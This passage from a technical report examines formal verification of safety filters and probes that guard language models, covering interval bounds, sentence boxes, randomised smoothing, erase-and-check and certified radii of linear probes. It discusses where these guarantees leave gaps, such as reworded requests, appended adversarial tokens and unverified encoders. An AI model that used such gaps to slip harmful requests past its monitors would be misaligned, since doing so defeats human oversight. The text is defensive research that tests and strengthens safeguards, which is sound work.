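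The embedding gap is the mismatch between vectors and meanings, and it can undermine a proof in two ways. The set being verified may contain hardly any real sentences, which makes the proof true but useless, or it may contain sentences that should get a different verdict.

### Boxes around interchangeable words

In 2019, two groups applied interval bound propagation to text classifiers. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, starts from a list of permitted substitutes for each word. At each position, the method computes bounds that contain the vectors of all permitted words, then passes these bounds through the network. For a sentence of 20 words with ten alternatives each, it looks up 200 vectors and covers all 10²⁰ versions in a single pass.

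A box also contains points that match none of the words, and these can make a proof fail. Suppose "weapon" has the vector (1, 0), its substitute "firearm" has (0, 1), and a toy guard flags a text when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is at least zero. Both words score 0.5, so the guard flags both. But the smallest box around them also contains (0, 0), which scores −0.5, so the proof fails.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses a tighter set called a simplex, which contains only the weighted averages of the permitted versions. In the example, the simplex is the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The score is 0.5 everywhere on that line, so the proof succeeds. A linear function on a simplex takes its lowest value at a corner, so the program only has to try each permitted version to get exact limits for the first layer. It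 uses ordinary intervals for the later layers. The paper also covers swapped characters, for models that read text letter by letter.

Both groups trained their networks to keep the limits tight, as Gowal and colleagues had done for images. These networks had on the order of 100,000 parameters, according to the survey in *NLP Verification*, and two to four layers, according to *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023). The approach does not extend to deep models. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, a widely used transformer with about 110 million parameters, the limits grew exponentially with depth and certified nothing.

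The first verifier for transformers, which Shi and colleagues presented in 2020, instead proved robustness for every point within a certain distance of a word's vector, whether or not another word lies there. Casadio and colleagues note in *ANTONIO* that Shi's team verified transformers with at most three layers and considered BERT too challenging. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues presented DeepT, which passes zonotopes through the network instead of CROWN's linear limits. It proved robustness over larger distances and handled larger transformers, though these still had only about a million parameters. Liu and colleagues continued this line of work in 2026 by verifying six-layer classifiers.

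Few of these researchers studied anything like a guard. Most used film reviews, restaurant reviews or news articles. Among the nine earlier deterministic methods that Casadio and colleagues compare with their own, the one exception is a 2021 verifier for recurrent networks (an older design that reads a text word by word), which its developers also applied to toxic comments.

The lists of substitutes can be wrong. Casadio and colleagues mention a dataset in which a classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing "good" with "best" can change the correct answer, and when it does, a classifier proven to keep the same verdict must be wrong on at least one version. Replacing single words also keeps the sentence's structure, so it can't turn "How do I build a bomb?" into "What goes into a homemade explosive?"

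### Boxes around a sentence and its variants

To cover rewordings, both of Casadio's co-authored papers build boxes for whole sentences instead of single words. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a machine, which several laws and proposals require it to disclose when asked. People can ask this in many different ways. The R-U-A-Robot dataset contains 6,800 sentences, some of which ask it and some of which only appear to. A second dataset has 2,917 medical and non-medical questions, because a system may need to recognise medical questions to avoid giving medical advice.

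For the question "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", the procedure is as follows.

1. A program writes six variants, for example by deleting a word, changing the word order or changing a tense.
2. An encoder, which is a transformer that turns a sentence into a vector, produces 384 numbers for each of the seven sentences. A standard statistical method reduces these to 30.
3. The program rotates the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the sentences differ most.
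4. For each of the 30 coordinates, it takes the lowest and highest value among the seven sentences. These 30 ranges form the box.
5. A verifier tries to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the verdict "asks about identity".

The rotation matters because sentences rarely vary along a single coordinate. The smallest box that contains the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), with sides parallel to the axes, has area 1, and nearly all of it is far from both points. Turning the axes by 45 degrees shrinks the box to the line segment between the points.

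The classifier has 30 inputs, one layer of 128 ReLU units and two outputs. That makes 30 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 2 + 2 = 4,226 parameters, which is few enough for a complete verifier to handle.

An alternative to step 4 is to draw a small cube around each sentence, as in work on images. Casadio and colleagues call the result "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless", because a cube small enough to verify is unlikely to contain any other sentence.

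### Larger boxes are harder to prove

*NLP Verification* measured this trade-off. Casadio and colleagues generated many further variants, embedded them, and counted how many fell inside the boxes. They also recorded the share of boxes for which ERAN, an incomplete verifier, could prove the correct verdict. They ran these tests on a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

| Data | Set of inputs | Boxes proved | New variants inside the boxes |
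|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | cubes with sides of 0.01 | 88.7% | 2.0% |
| Robot questions | cubes with sides of 0.1 | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Robot questions | boxes around word-level variants | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| Robot questions | one large box | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Medical questions | cubes with sides of 0.01 | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Medical questions | cubes with sides of 0.1 | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical questions | boxes around rephrased sentences | 50.1% | 28.7% |
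| Medical questions | one large box | 0.0% | 37.1% |

For medical questions, 97.9 percent of the small cubes were proved, but the small cubes contain only ten of the 11,209 new variants. Cubes with sides ten times as long have 10³⁰ times the volume in 30 dimensions and contain over a quarter of the variants, but ERAN could prove only one in 20 of these larger cubes.

Boxes around variants do better than cubes of similar volume because their shape follows the sentences. For medical questions, the share proved rises from 5.0 percent with cubes to 50.1 percent with boxes at about the same coverage, though the boxes are somewhat larger. Volume is a poor guide to usefulness in general, since the boxes around word-level variants take up only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the region spanned by the dataset but contain nearly half of the new variants.

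Better verifiers and training considerably increase the number of proofs. Casadio and colleagues trained the classifier on the worst point that a search could find in each box. The complete verifier Marabou then proved 45.1 percent of the boxes for word-level variants of robot questions and 82.2 percent of those for rephrased medical questions. α,β-CROWN raised the second figure to 88.4 percent. The worst-point training lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on each dataset. Adding the rephrased sentences to the training data instead lowered the share of proved medical boxes from 61.6 to 38.2 percent.

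The coverage column in the table can overstate what has been proved, because it counts variants in all boxes, including those that no verifier could prove. If proved and unproved boxes are equally likely to contain a new variant, the best proofs cover roughly a fifth of the new robot variants and a quarter of the medical ones. All of the new robot variants were edits to characters and words, such as typos and repeated words. Questions that an attacker rewrites from scratch would probably fall outside the boxes more often.

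The numbers are higher in a later experiment in the same work, which used a language model called Vicuna to rephrase sentences, combined the results with character and word edits, and built boxes around 16 variants per sentence. The proved boxes contained 70.6 percent of medical variants and 21.7 percent of robot variants, almost the same as the shares of boxes proved, 73.5 and 21.9 percent. We would expect this match if the counted variants were largely the ones used to build the boxes, and the number of variants per sentence is also the same. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about sentences that the developers have not seen.

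### Sentences that land in the wrong box

A box that contains many rewordings of a sentence may also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues tested for this with 40,270 variants of sentences that do not ask about identity. In the worst case, 101 of them fell into proved boxes for robot questions, affecting three of the 3,400 boxes. One of these was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". No sentence with a different meaning fell into any of the 989 medical boxes.

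These rates are low, but they describe a random sample of variants, and an attacker would search for exceptions. If a verifier proves that a guard flags everything in a box, any innocent sentence inside will be refused unnecessarily, but if it proves that the guard passes everything, any dangerous sentence inside will be let through. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only boxes for the sentences that a filter should catch.

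Some boxes are wrong from the start because the program that writes the variants sometimes changes the meaning. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. It turned the medical query "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" When two people checked 50 of its robot variants, one judged that 20 percent no longer fit their label and the other said 24 percent, and they often disagreed on which ones. A developer who wants to remove bad variants therefore needs a judgement about meaning, which nobody could write down as a specification in the first place.

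Casadio and colleagues tried an automatic filter that keeps a variant only if its vector points in roughly the same direction as the original's. The filter raised the share of proved boxes for robot questions from 15.9 to 21.9 percent. But it uses the same encoder as the boxes, so it cannot detect when the encoder places two different meanings close together.

Training on the boxes also makes the filter raise more alarms, both correct and false. The version trained on Vicuna's variants, before any filtering, caught 98.6 percent of robot questions in the test set, compared with 91.3 percent for the ordinary classifier. But only 85.0 percent of its alarms were correct, compared with 95.7 percent for the ordinary classifier.

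### The encoder stays outside the proof

The verified classifier has about 4,200 parameters, and the encoder in front of it has 22 million. No verifier has established where the encoder maps a sentence. A certificate therefore guarantees that the filter flags any text the encoder maps into a given box. Only sampling supports the claim that the encoder maps rewordings of a question into that box.

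When a text arrives, the application runs the encoder and then the classifier, so no proof is needed to get the verdict. The certificate is useful only for predicting verdicts on untested texts, and those predictions depend on the unverified encoder.

In these experiments, encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters produced boxes with more than 10⁵⁰ times the volume of the small encoder's, although a better encoder might be expected to group sentences by meaning more neatly and so make the boxes smaller. Marabou proved about 11 to 12 percent of the larger boxes for robot questions and 20 to 25 percent for medical ones, far fewer medical boxes than with the small encoder. A company that puts a small head on a large, capable backbone could face the same problem.

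Casadio and colleagues nevertheless see verified filters as the practical way forward, since they expect language models to keep outgrowing verifiers. They propose that a small verified classifier read each query before the language model does and send critical ones to a tightly controlled rule-based system. They turned their classifiers and boxes into safeNLP, a set of problems that the yearly verification contest has included since 2024. The safeNLP description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* repeats the suggestion that verified models can serve as filters for larger systems.

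The contest shows that verification speed is no longer the main obstacle for a filter of this size. In Ladner and colleagues' 2026 results, α,β-CROWN left 209 problems open in the whole main track. At least 200 of these concern image networks, so at most nine safeNLP problems remained open. However, some problems are settled by finding a counterexample, and a counterexample in a box need not correspond to any sentence. A person can look at a counterexample for an image network, but here it is a list of 30 numbers that nobody can convert back into text.

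### Majority votes over randomly altered texts

Other methods run the guard on many altered copies of a text and derive a guarantee from the verdicts. Because they don't analyse the guard's internals, they can be applied to guards with billions of parameters. Randomised smoothing, for example, alters the text at random and takes a majority vote of the verdicts.

Random deletion gives the simplest version for text. Suppose the method keeps each word with a probability of 10 percent and joins the remaining words into a shorter text. An attacker then replaces, inserts or removes k words. If the random deletion happens to remove all the words involved, the shortened text is the same as it would have been without the attack. This happens with probability 0.9ᵏ, so the attack can change the share of flagged copies by at most:

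1 − 0.9ᵏ

Changing three words can shift the share of copies that the guard flags by at most 27.1 percentage points. If the guard flags 80 percent of the copies of a harmful prompt, it still flags at least 52.9 percent after any change to three words, so the majority verdict stands. For four words the limit is 34.4 points, which could lower the share to 45.6 percent, so the guarantee for this prompt covers changes to at most three words.

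The true share of copies that the guard flags has to be estimated, because nobody can run the guard on every possible copy. With 5,000 random copies, a standard statistical bound puts the error at about 2.1 points with 99 percent confidence, so the guard would have to flag about 82.1 percent of the sample to show that the true share is at least 80 percent. The guarantee therefore has a small, known probability of being wrong. It also covers only the voting procedure, so the original guard may still change its verdict after a single edit.

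This guarantee reduces accuracy. When harm depends on two particular words occurring together, both remain in only one copy out of 100, and the vote will usually miss them. Keeping more words makes the guard more accurate but weakens the guarantee. If the method keeps half the words or more, the formula no longer guarantees that the majority verdict will stay the same when even one word is changed.

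Most published methods replace words with random substitutes instead of deleting them, which preserves more of the text but protects only against substitutions from a fixed list. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, an early method from 2020, gains some robustness only if its accuracy on unaltered texts falls from 96 to 82 percent. The paper attributes this to SAFER's random substitutions, which connect many words with unrelated meanings. Its own method, CISS, certified the correct verdict for 76.45 percent of film reviews and 90.58 percent of Yelp reviews, about seven points more than the next best method on each. Changed words matter less when judging whether a review is positive than when judging whether a prompt is harmful, because a review usually repeats its opinion in several places, whereas one clause can make a long prompt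 dangerous.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Among the smoothing methods that Casadio and colleagues list, the number of copies per text ranges from 5,000 to about 30,000. The largest model among them has on the order of a billion parameters, far more than any exact verifier can handle. But running even the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 5,000 full-length copies takes about as much computation as running a model of 3 trillion parameters once. A developer could certify a sample of prompts offline, but hardly every prompt that users send.

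### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, a deterministic method designed for safety filters, with a short proof. Some attacks add a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request to make the filter or the main model misclassify it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt and on shortened versions with some tokens removed, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more tokens than the method erases, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, erase-and-check also flags the version with the added tokens.

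The guarantee holds for any filter that gives the same text the same verdict each time, whatever its size. It also makes the share of harmful requests caught under attack easy to estimate, because this share is at least as high as the filter's ordinary detection rate on the same requests without the added tokens. The cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which up to 20 may come from the attacker, the numbers of checks are:

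| Position of the added tokens | Checks |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered through the prompt | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

The first is practical for a small filter, and a developer can run the 21 checks in parallel, but the last is infeasible. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* identifies running time as the method's main limitation.

Each additional check also gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the texts it reads, running 21 checks per prompt could raise the rate for prompts to as much as 1.05 percent. The actual rate may be lower, since shortened versions of one prompt resemble each other, or higher, since cutting a prompt can create a harmful one. For example, removing the last two words of "How do I make a bomb disposal robot?" leaves "How do I make a bomb". In the 2023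 paper's experiments, accuracy on safe prompts falls as the method erases more tokens, especially when Llama 2 is the filter.

Some of these false alarms are unavoidable, because the guarantee keeps a harmful request flagged whatever the user adds within the limit, even a note that makes it harmless, such as the one about staff training in the previous section. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request itself. If the filter misses the reworded request, it gets through despite the erasing, so erase-and-check doesn't protect against the changes of wording that the boxes around sentences were meant to capture.

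## Certifying a safety classifier's last layer

The previous section drew boxes around sentences based on permitted changes to a single text. A developer can also run thousands of harmful prompts through a guard's backbone, draw a region around the resulting vectors, and try to prove that the head flags every point in it. Kezins and colleagues did this in May 2026 for three safety classifiers they had trained themselves, and for all three they found points inside the boxes that the classifier would let through. The proofs are correct, but readers can learn much less about the classifiers from them than they might expect from a proof.

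### The lowest score in a box

Each classifier has a linear head. From the backbone's vector of d numbers, the head computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and turns z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The guard flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold τ. Since the sigmoid rises whenever z rises, the lowest score in any region occurs where z is lowest.

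In a box, each coordinate xᵢ ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ independently of the others. As with the toy guard in the first section, z is therefore lowest at the corner where every coordinate with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every coordinate with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b

If σ(z_min) is above τ, the guard flags the whole box and the verdict is UNSAT. Otherwise the verdict is SAT, and the corner that gives z_min is a counterexample.

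In this example, the head has weights (2, −1, 1), b = −1 and a threshold of 0.5. Three harmful prompts have the vectors below. The smallest box containing these vectors runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate, 0 to 3 in the second and 0 to 2 in the third.

| Point | Vector | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Prompt B | (2, 2, 0) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Prompt C | (3, 3, 2) | 4 | 0.98 |
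| Worst corner of the box | (1, 3, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |

The worst corner takes the lowest values of the first and third coordinates, because their weights are positive, and the highest value of the second, because its weight is negative. The verdict is SAT, although the guard flags all three prompts. If the second coordinate ran only from 0 to 0.5, z_min would be 0.5, the lowest score would be 0.62, and the verdict would be UNSAT.

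This is the rule from interval bound propagation applied to one layer, where its bounds are exact. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, describes this splitting by sign as standard interval arithmetic. Its use on regions of harmful prompts was new in May. The work grows in proportion to d, so a vector of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 small comparisons.

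Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the data, as ANTONIO does for its boxes around sentences. They apply the same rotation to the weights, which leaves every score unchanged, so the calculation stays exact.

### Three classifiers and 10,000 toxic prompts

The three classifiers use BERT, GPT-2 (a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as backbones. Kezins and colleagues trained them on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset for training guards, and built the regions from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, much of it implicit. No company uses any of the three as a guard.

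They tested each classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen prompts and chose two thresholds. The first gives the best balance between catching harmful prompts and letting harmless ones through. The second, which they call pessimistic, is the lowest score of any harmful test prompt. In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

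| Backbone | AUC | Balanced threshold | Pessimistic threshold | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9560 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.8229 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9937 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

Kezins and colleagues then drew a single box around all 10,000 harmful prompts. Separately, they used a clustering program to find dense groups of prompts and drew a box around each group. Both methods gave SAT for all three classifiers at both thresholds. For the clustered boxes, they report one verdict per classifier but not how many boxes failed.

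Before verifying anything, they had also checked how well such boxes describe harm by fitting them to 9,900 prompts and testing them on held-out prompts. Llama's single box contained only 23 percent of the held-out harmful prompts, and its clustered boxes reached a recall of 28 percent at best. The classifier itself caught all 100 harmful test prompts. Even an UNSAT verdict for Llama's single box would therefore have covered less than a quarter of new harmful prompts from the same dataset.

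The number of coordinates explains much of the low figure, which Kezins and colleagues take to mean that the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a vast area. On one coordinate, a new prompt has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. If the coordinates were independent, it would have about an 86 percent chance of staying inside all 768 ranges of the standard BERT or GPT-2, and about a 44 percent chance of staying inside all 4,096 ranges of Llama. GPT-2's single box contained 83 percent. Rotating the box to fit the 9,900 prompts probably lowers both chances, especially when there are many coordinates, because the box then fits those prompts more closely than new ones.

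GPT-2's box had the opposite defect. Kezins and colleagues report a precision of 56 percent for it, defined as the share of harmless prompts that stay outside the box, so 44 of the 100 harmless test prompts were inside. Under the usual definition, the share of prompts inside the box that are harmful, its precision would be about 65 percent. An UNSAT verdict for this box would prove that the guard wrongly flags those 44 harmless prompts too.

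### Why the single boxes had to fail

The last column of the table shows that each classifier scored at least one harmful prompt far below both thresholds, and so missed it. One example that Kezins and colleagues print is a list of insults about women, followed by an unrelated reply about news articles. A box drawn around all 10,000 prompts contains these misses, so its verdict must be SAT, and scoring the prompts would have shown this without a proof.

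Kezins and colleagues cite the low scores as confirmation that the SAT verdicts reflect real failures and not just the shape of the boxes. The failures are real, but the scoring revealed them, rather than the SAT verdicts. The clustered boxes differ slightly because the clustering program leaves out prompts that belong to no dense group, and the worst misses may have been among those omitted prompts.

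Suppose, then, that a guard flags every prompt used to build the region. The tightest convex region around the prompts is their convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of their vectors. Casadio and colleagues call the hull the ideal shape for a set of sentences and use boxes only because nobody can compute a precise hull in many dimensions. With a linear head, nobody needs to compute it. If a point is a weighted average of the prompts, with weights a₁, a₂ and so on that add up to 1, then

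z(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …) = a₁z(x₁) + a₂z(x₂) + …

where x₁ and x₂ now stand for whole vectors. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number that goes into it, so the lowest score in the hull is the lowest score of any prompt. In the example above, that is prompt B's 0.73. A proof about the hull thus establishes exactly what a developer learns by scoring the prompts one at a time.

The hull also contains almost no new prompts. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested how often new images fall inside the hull of a training set. When they used only 30 of the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes, 14 percent of new handwritten digits fell inside. For two collections of photographs, one of which had a million training images, the figure was 1 percent or less. They also cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a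 ball, which implies that a hull in 768 dimensions would need roughly 10¹¹² samples before it was likely to contain the next one. The proof does not cover prompts outside the hull, although a guard may well flag them.

The box covers more space than the hull, and some new prompts land in the extra space, but most of it lies far from any prompt. If all coordinates followed independent bell curves and mattered equally to the score, the worst corner of the box would be about √d times as far below the average z as the lowest-scoring prompt. The factor is 28 for 768 coordinates and 64 for 4,096. This is the extreme case, and the factor is smaller when a few coordinates dominate the score, but it shows why a large box can fail certification even if the guard flags every known example by a wide margin.

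There may be no text that produces the worst corner. Kezins and colleagues call it "fundamentally impossible" to turn such a point back into a prompt, because one vector compresses everything that came before it. That explanation is doubtful for two of their three backbones. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that models of the GPT-2 and Llama type almost surely give every prompt a different final vector, so a final vector that comes from a prompt identifies that prompt.

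In practice, the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the vectors for all token positions, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies a problem that also requires them. Nobody has an efficient method that uses the final vector alone. The embedding gap is a deeper obstacle, because almost every point in a box belongs to no prompt. A corner where thousands of coordinates reach their extremes at once is especially unlikely to belong to one, so a SAT verdict there is no evidence that an attacker can get a harmful prompt through.

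### Gaussian mixtures

Kezins and colleagues also tried a softer kind of region. A Gaussian mixture describes the harmful vectors as a blend of K bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has a share π of the total, a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. A linear function of a bell-shaped cloud follows a bell curve, so for each cloud z has the mean w·μ + b and the variance wᵀΣw. The threshold on this scale is t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The probability that a point drawn from the mixture scores above the threshold is

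P = Σ π · [1 − Φ((t − mean) / standard deviation)]

where the sum runs over the clouds and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a single cloud whose z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, P is 91 percent at a threshold of 0.5 (t = 0) but 66 percent at a threshold of 0.8 (t = 1.39).

The next table compares these probabilities with how the classifiers did on the 200 test prompts.

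| Backbone | Threshold | Probability under the mixture | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The mixture figures, which Kezins and colleagues call certified coverage, do not measure the share of prompts caught. BERT's 100 percent at a threshold of 0.13 is a rounded probability, and the guard misses at least one of the 10,000 prompts the figure is based on, which scores 0.070. GPT-2 also has the highest mixture figure at the balanced thresholds, although it has by far the lowest AUC, catches the fewest harmful test prompts and raises the most false alarms.

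BERT's figure is the easiest to analyze because its mixture has only one cloud, with a full covariance matrix. The fitted mean and variance of z are therefore the mean and variance of z over the 10,000 prompts, apart from any small correction that the fitting software adds. The procedure amounts to assuming that the prompts' z values follow a bell curve and calculating the share above the threshold. Counting the prompts above the threshold would give that share directly, without any assumption about the distribution's shape, but Kezins and colleagues do not report the count. It would also help explain why the mixture gives 55 percent when the classifier flagged 86 of 100 test prompts. That gap is much too large for chance, so either the test prompts are unlike the other 10,000 or the bell curve fits badly.

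The jump from 55 to 100 percent is possible only if BERT's bell curve is narrow and centred close to the balanced threshold, so that a small change in the threshold moves many prompts from one side to the other. A histogram of the scores would also show this. The lower threshold is hardly a remedy, because at 0.13 the classifier flags 59 of 100 harmless prompts.

For Llama, the mixture also assumes that coordinates within each cloud are uncorrelated. Kezins and colleagues made this assumption because a full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million separate entries, too many to estimate from 10,000 prompts. Ignoring correlations can change the result. If two coordinates each have weight 1 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the average z is 2 above the threshold, then the probability that z exceeds the threshold is 85 percent. Leaving out the correlation raises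 the estimate to 92 percent, whereas leaving out a negative correlation would lower it. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for Llama may understate how widely the harmful vectors spread.

### The case for the method

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They state that the proofs cover only the head, not the backbone, that boxes fit poorly in high dimensions, and that harms missing from the sample get no certificate. Their sample contains only toxic language, so it doesn't cover weapons or self-harm.

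A classifier's results on one kind of harm can be a poor predictor of its results on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85 percent of a curated set of violations but only 54 percent of hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, with a similar false alarm rate on both.

The method is exact and takes little compute, with all the experiments, including training, using about four hours of GPU time. An auditor can apply it to a finished guard without retraining, whereas randomised smoothing usually requires retraining, and two auditors with the same weights and the same region will get the same result. But these are advantages of the arithmetic, which was never the difficult part for a linear head, because the weights already show that the guard flags exactly those vectors on one side of a flat boundary. Nobody knows which vectors harmful prompts will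 produce, and the method estimates that from a sample, just as ordinary testing does.

### A more informative specification

It is better to measure the region on prompts that were not used to build it. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) describes this approach for sets of states that a physical system can reach, which involves fitting the smallest set around some samples, then using fresh samples to estimate how much the set misses. Suppose a developer does this for a guard, the verifier returns UNSAT for the region, and 1,000 fresh harmful prompts all fall inside it. Then, with 99 percent confidence, fewer than 0.46 percent of harmful prompts from that source fall outside the region, so the guard misses fewer than 0.46 percent of them.

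However, the developer could have scored the 1,000 prompts directly. If the guard flags them all, the same statistics give the same 0.46 percent without a region or a proof. Neither method helps much against an attacker, who does not draw prompts at random. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) warns that a set that misses very little probability can still be far from the true set, because it may leave out thin or separate parts.

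Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue more generally, in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, that specifications built from the neighbourhoods of known examples are overfitted. They describe a class by the ReLU units that are on or off for most of its members, then prove that every input with that pattern gets the right label. For handwritten digits, verified patterns covered up to 84 percent of unseen test images, whereas neighbourhoods of the training images covered none. A linear head has no ReLU units and so no such patterns, but a head like GLiGuard's has both. The set of inputs that share a pattern would probably fit harmful prompts better than a box, but a developer would still have to run the backbone on a text to learn whether it belongs to the set.

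A proof adds something to testing only if we can know that a whole class of texts falls in the region without running the guard on each one. That requires either a guard without a backbone or a proof about the backbone, which is infeasible for most guards.

Thapliyal took the second route in October 2026. The guard has 54,049 parameters and updates a hidden state token by token. It reads word vectors from the embedding table of Mamba-130M, a small language model, and does not use the rest of that model. The specification lets every number in every word vector change by up to δ, and a developer can check which substitute words lie within that distance.

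The formal results cover a simpler, purely linear version, whose state changes by the rule

new state = A · old state + B · word vector

Uncertainty about each word adds to the uncertainty left over from earlier words. Thapliyal proves that the total stays bounded for texts of any length if the absolute values in each row of A add up to less than 1. If the largest such sum is 0.9 and each word adds at most 0.01, the bounds on the state stay within 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 of its normal value. On a dataset of toxic comments, a training penalty that enforces this condition raised the share of correctly classified comments with a proved verdict from 41 to 59 percent.

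The limits are valid but can be wider than necessary, so Thapliyal's description of them as exact is too strong. Each step is exact for a box, but repeated steps do not account for how the coordinates depend on one another, as in the earlier example of a sum and a difference. The true share of robust verdicts may therefore be higher than 59 percent.

In the jailbreak tests, a plain logistic regression on the averaged word vectors detected attacks at least as well as the full recurrent guard, whose main advantage was supposed to be its certificate. Logistic regression can be certified too, although Thapliyal argues that only the recurrent guard offers formal certification. It is a linear head with a sigmoid, so the box formula applies to it directly. If every number in every word vector changes by at most δ, so does every number in their average, and z can fall by at most δ times the sum of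 the absolute weights. This certificate is exact and holds for a text of any length, with no condition on the classifier's training.

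## Certifying probes that read the large model's activations

A linear probe has the same form as the linear heads that Kezins and colleagues certified, but it takes its input from the main model instead of its own backbone. No guard is easier to verify, because a single division gives the exact distance within which the probe's classification cannot change. However, that distance is measured between activations, which a user can change only by changing the text.

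### The certified radius of a linear probe

Suppose a probe gives the activation x the score w·x + b, and this score exceeds the threshold by a margin m. Moving the activation by d changes the score by w·d. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) derives a certified radius for each of two ways to measure the move:

- If d may have any direction, the radius is m/‖w‖₂ in Euclidean distance, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
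- If every coordinate may move by up to the same amount, that amount is m/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is the box formula from the previous section, solved for the size of the box.

For example, a probe with 4,096 weights of size 0.01 and a margin of 3.2 has ‖w‖₂ = √0.4096 = 0.64, so its Euclidean radius is 3.2/0.64 = 5.0. Its absolute weights add up to 40.96, so its radius per coordinate is 3.2/40.96, or about 0.078. Both radii describe the same worst-case shift, because moving all 4,096 coordinates by 0.078 covers a Euclidean distance of 0.078 × 64 = 5.0. If a single weight of 0.64 replaced them all, both radii would be 5.0. For the same ‖w‖₂ and margin, a probe that relies on a few large weights therefore tolerates larger shifts when every coordinate may move.

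Whether 0.078 is large depends on the scale of the activations, which varies widely between models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compared two small language models with almost the same accuracy. The largest activation value was 148,480 in one and 160 in the other.

Many probes average their scores over all tokens. If every token's activation moves by at most 5.0, the average does too, and the certificate still holds. If only one token in 100 moved, its activation could move by 500 and the certificate would still hold. But changing a word rarely affects only one activation, because attention passes the change on to all later tokens.

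The probe in Anthropic's system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, and it flags an input if this average crosses the threshold at any token. Each running average is still a linear function of the activations, so a verifier can prove that the probe never flags an input in a box by checking each token separately. To prove that the probe flags every input in the box, the verifier has to solve one linear program covering all the tokens together, since different inputs may cross the threshold at different tokens.

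Linear guards like this probe can work well. Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of it on about 7,000 exchanges in which paid attackers had tried to get dangerous information. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe needed activations from all layers to do this well. That complicates the certificate, because the model computes each layer from the one before, but a box lets the layers vary independently and so contains many combinations of activations that the model cannot produce.

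### ReLU and polynomial probes

A ReLU probe puts a small network between the activations and the score. In the form that Kramár and colleagues give, with one layer of ReLUs, it computes

score = (1/n) · [A₁·ReLU(A₂·x₁) + … + A₁·ReLU(A₂·xₙ)]

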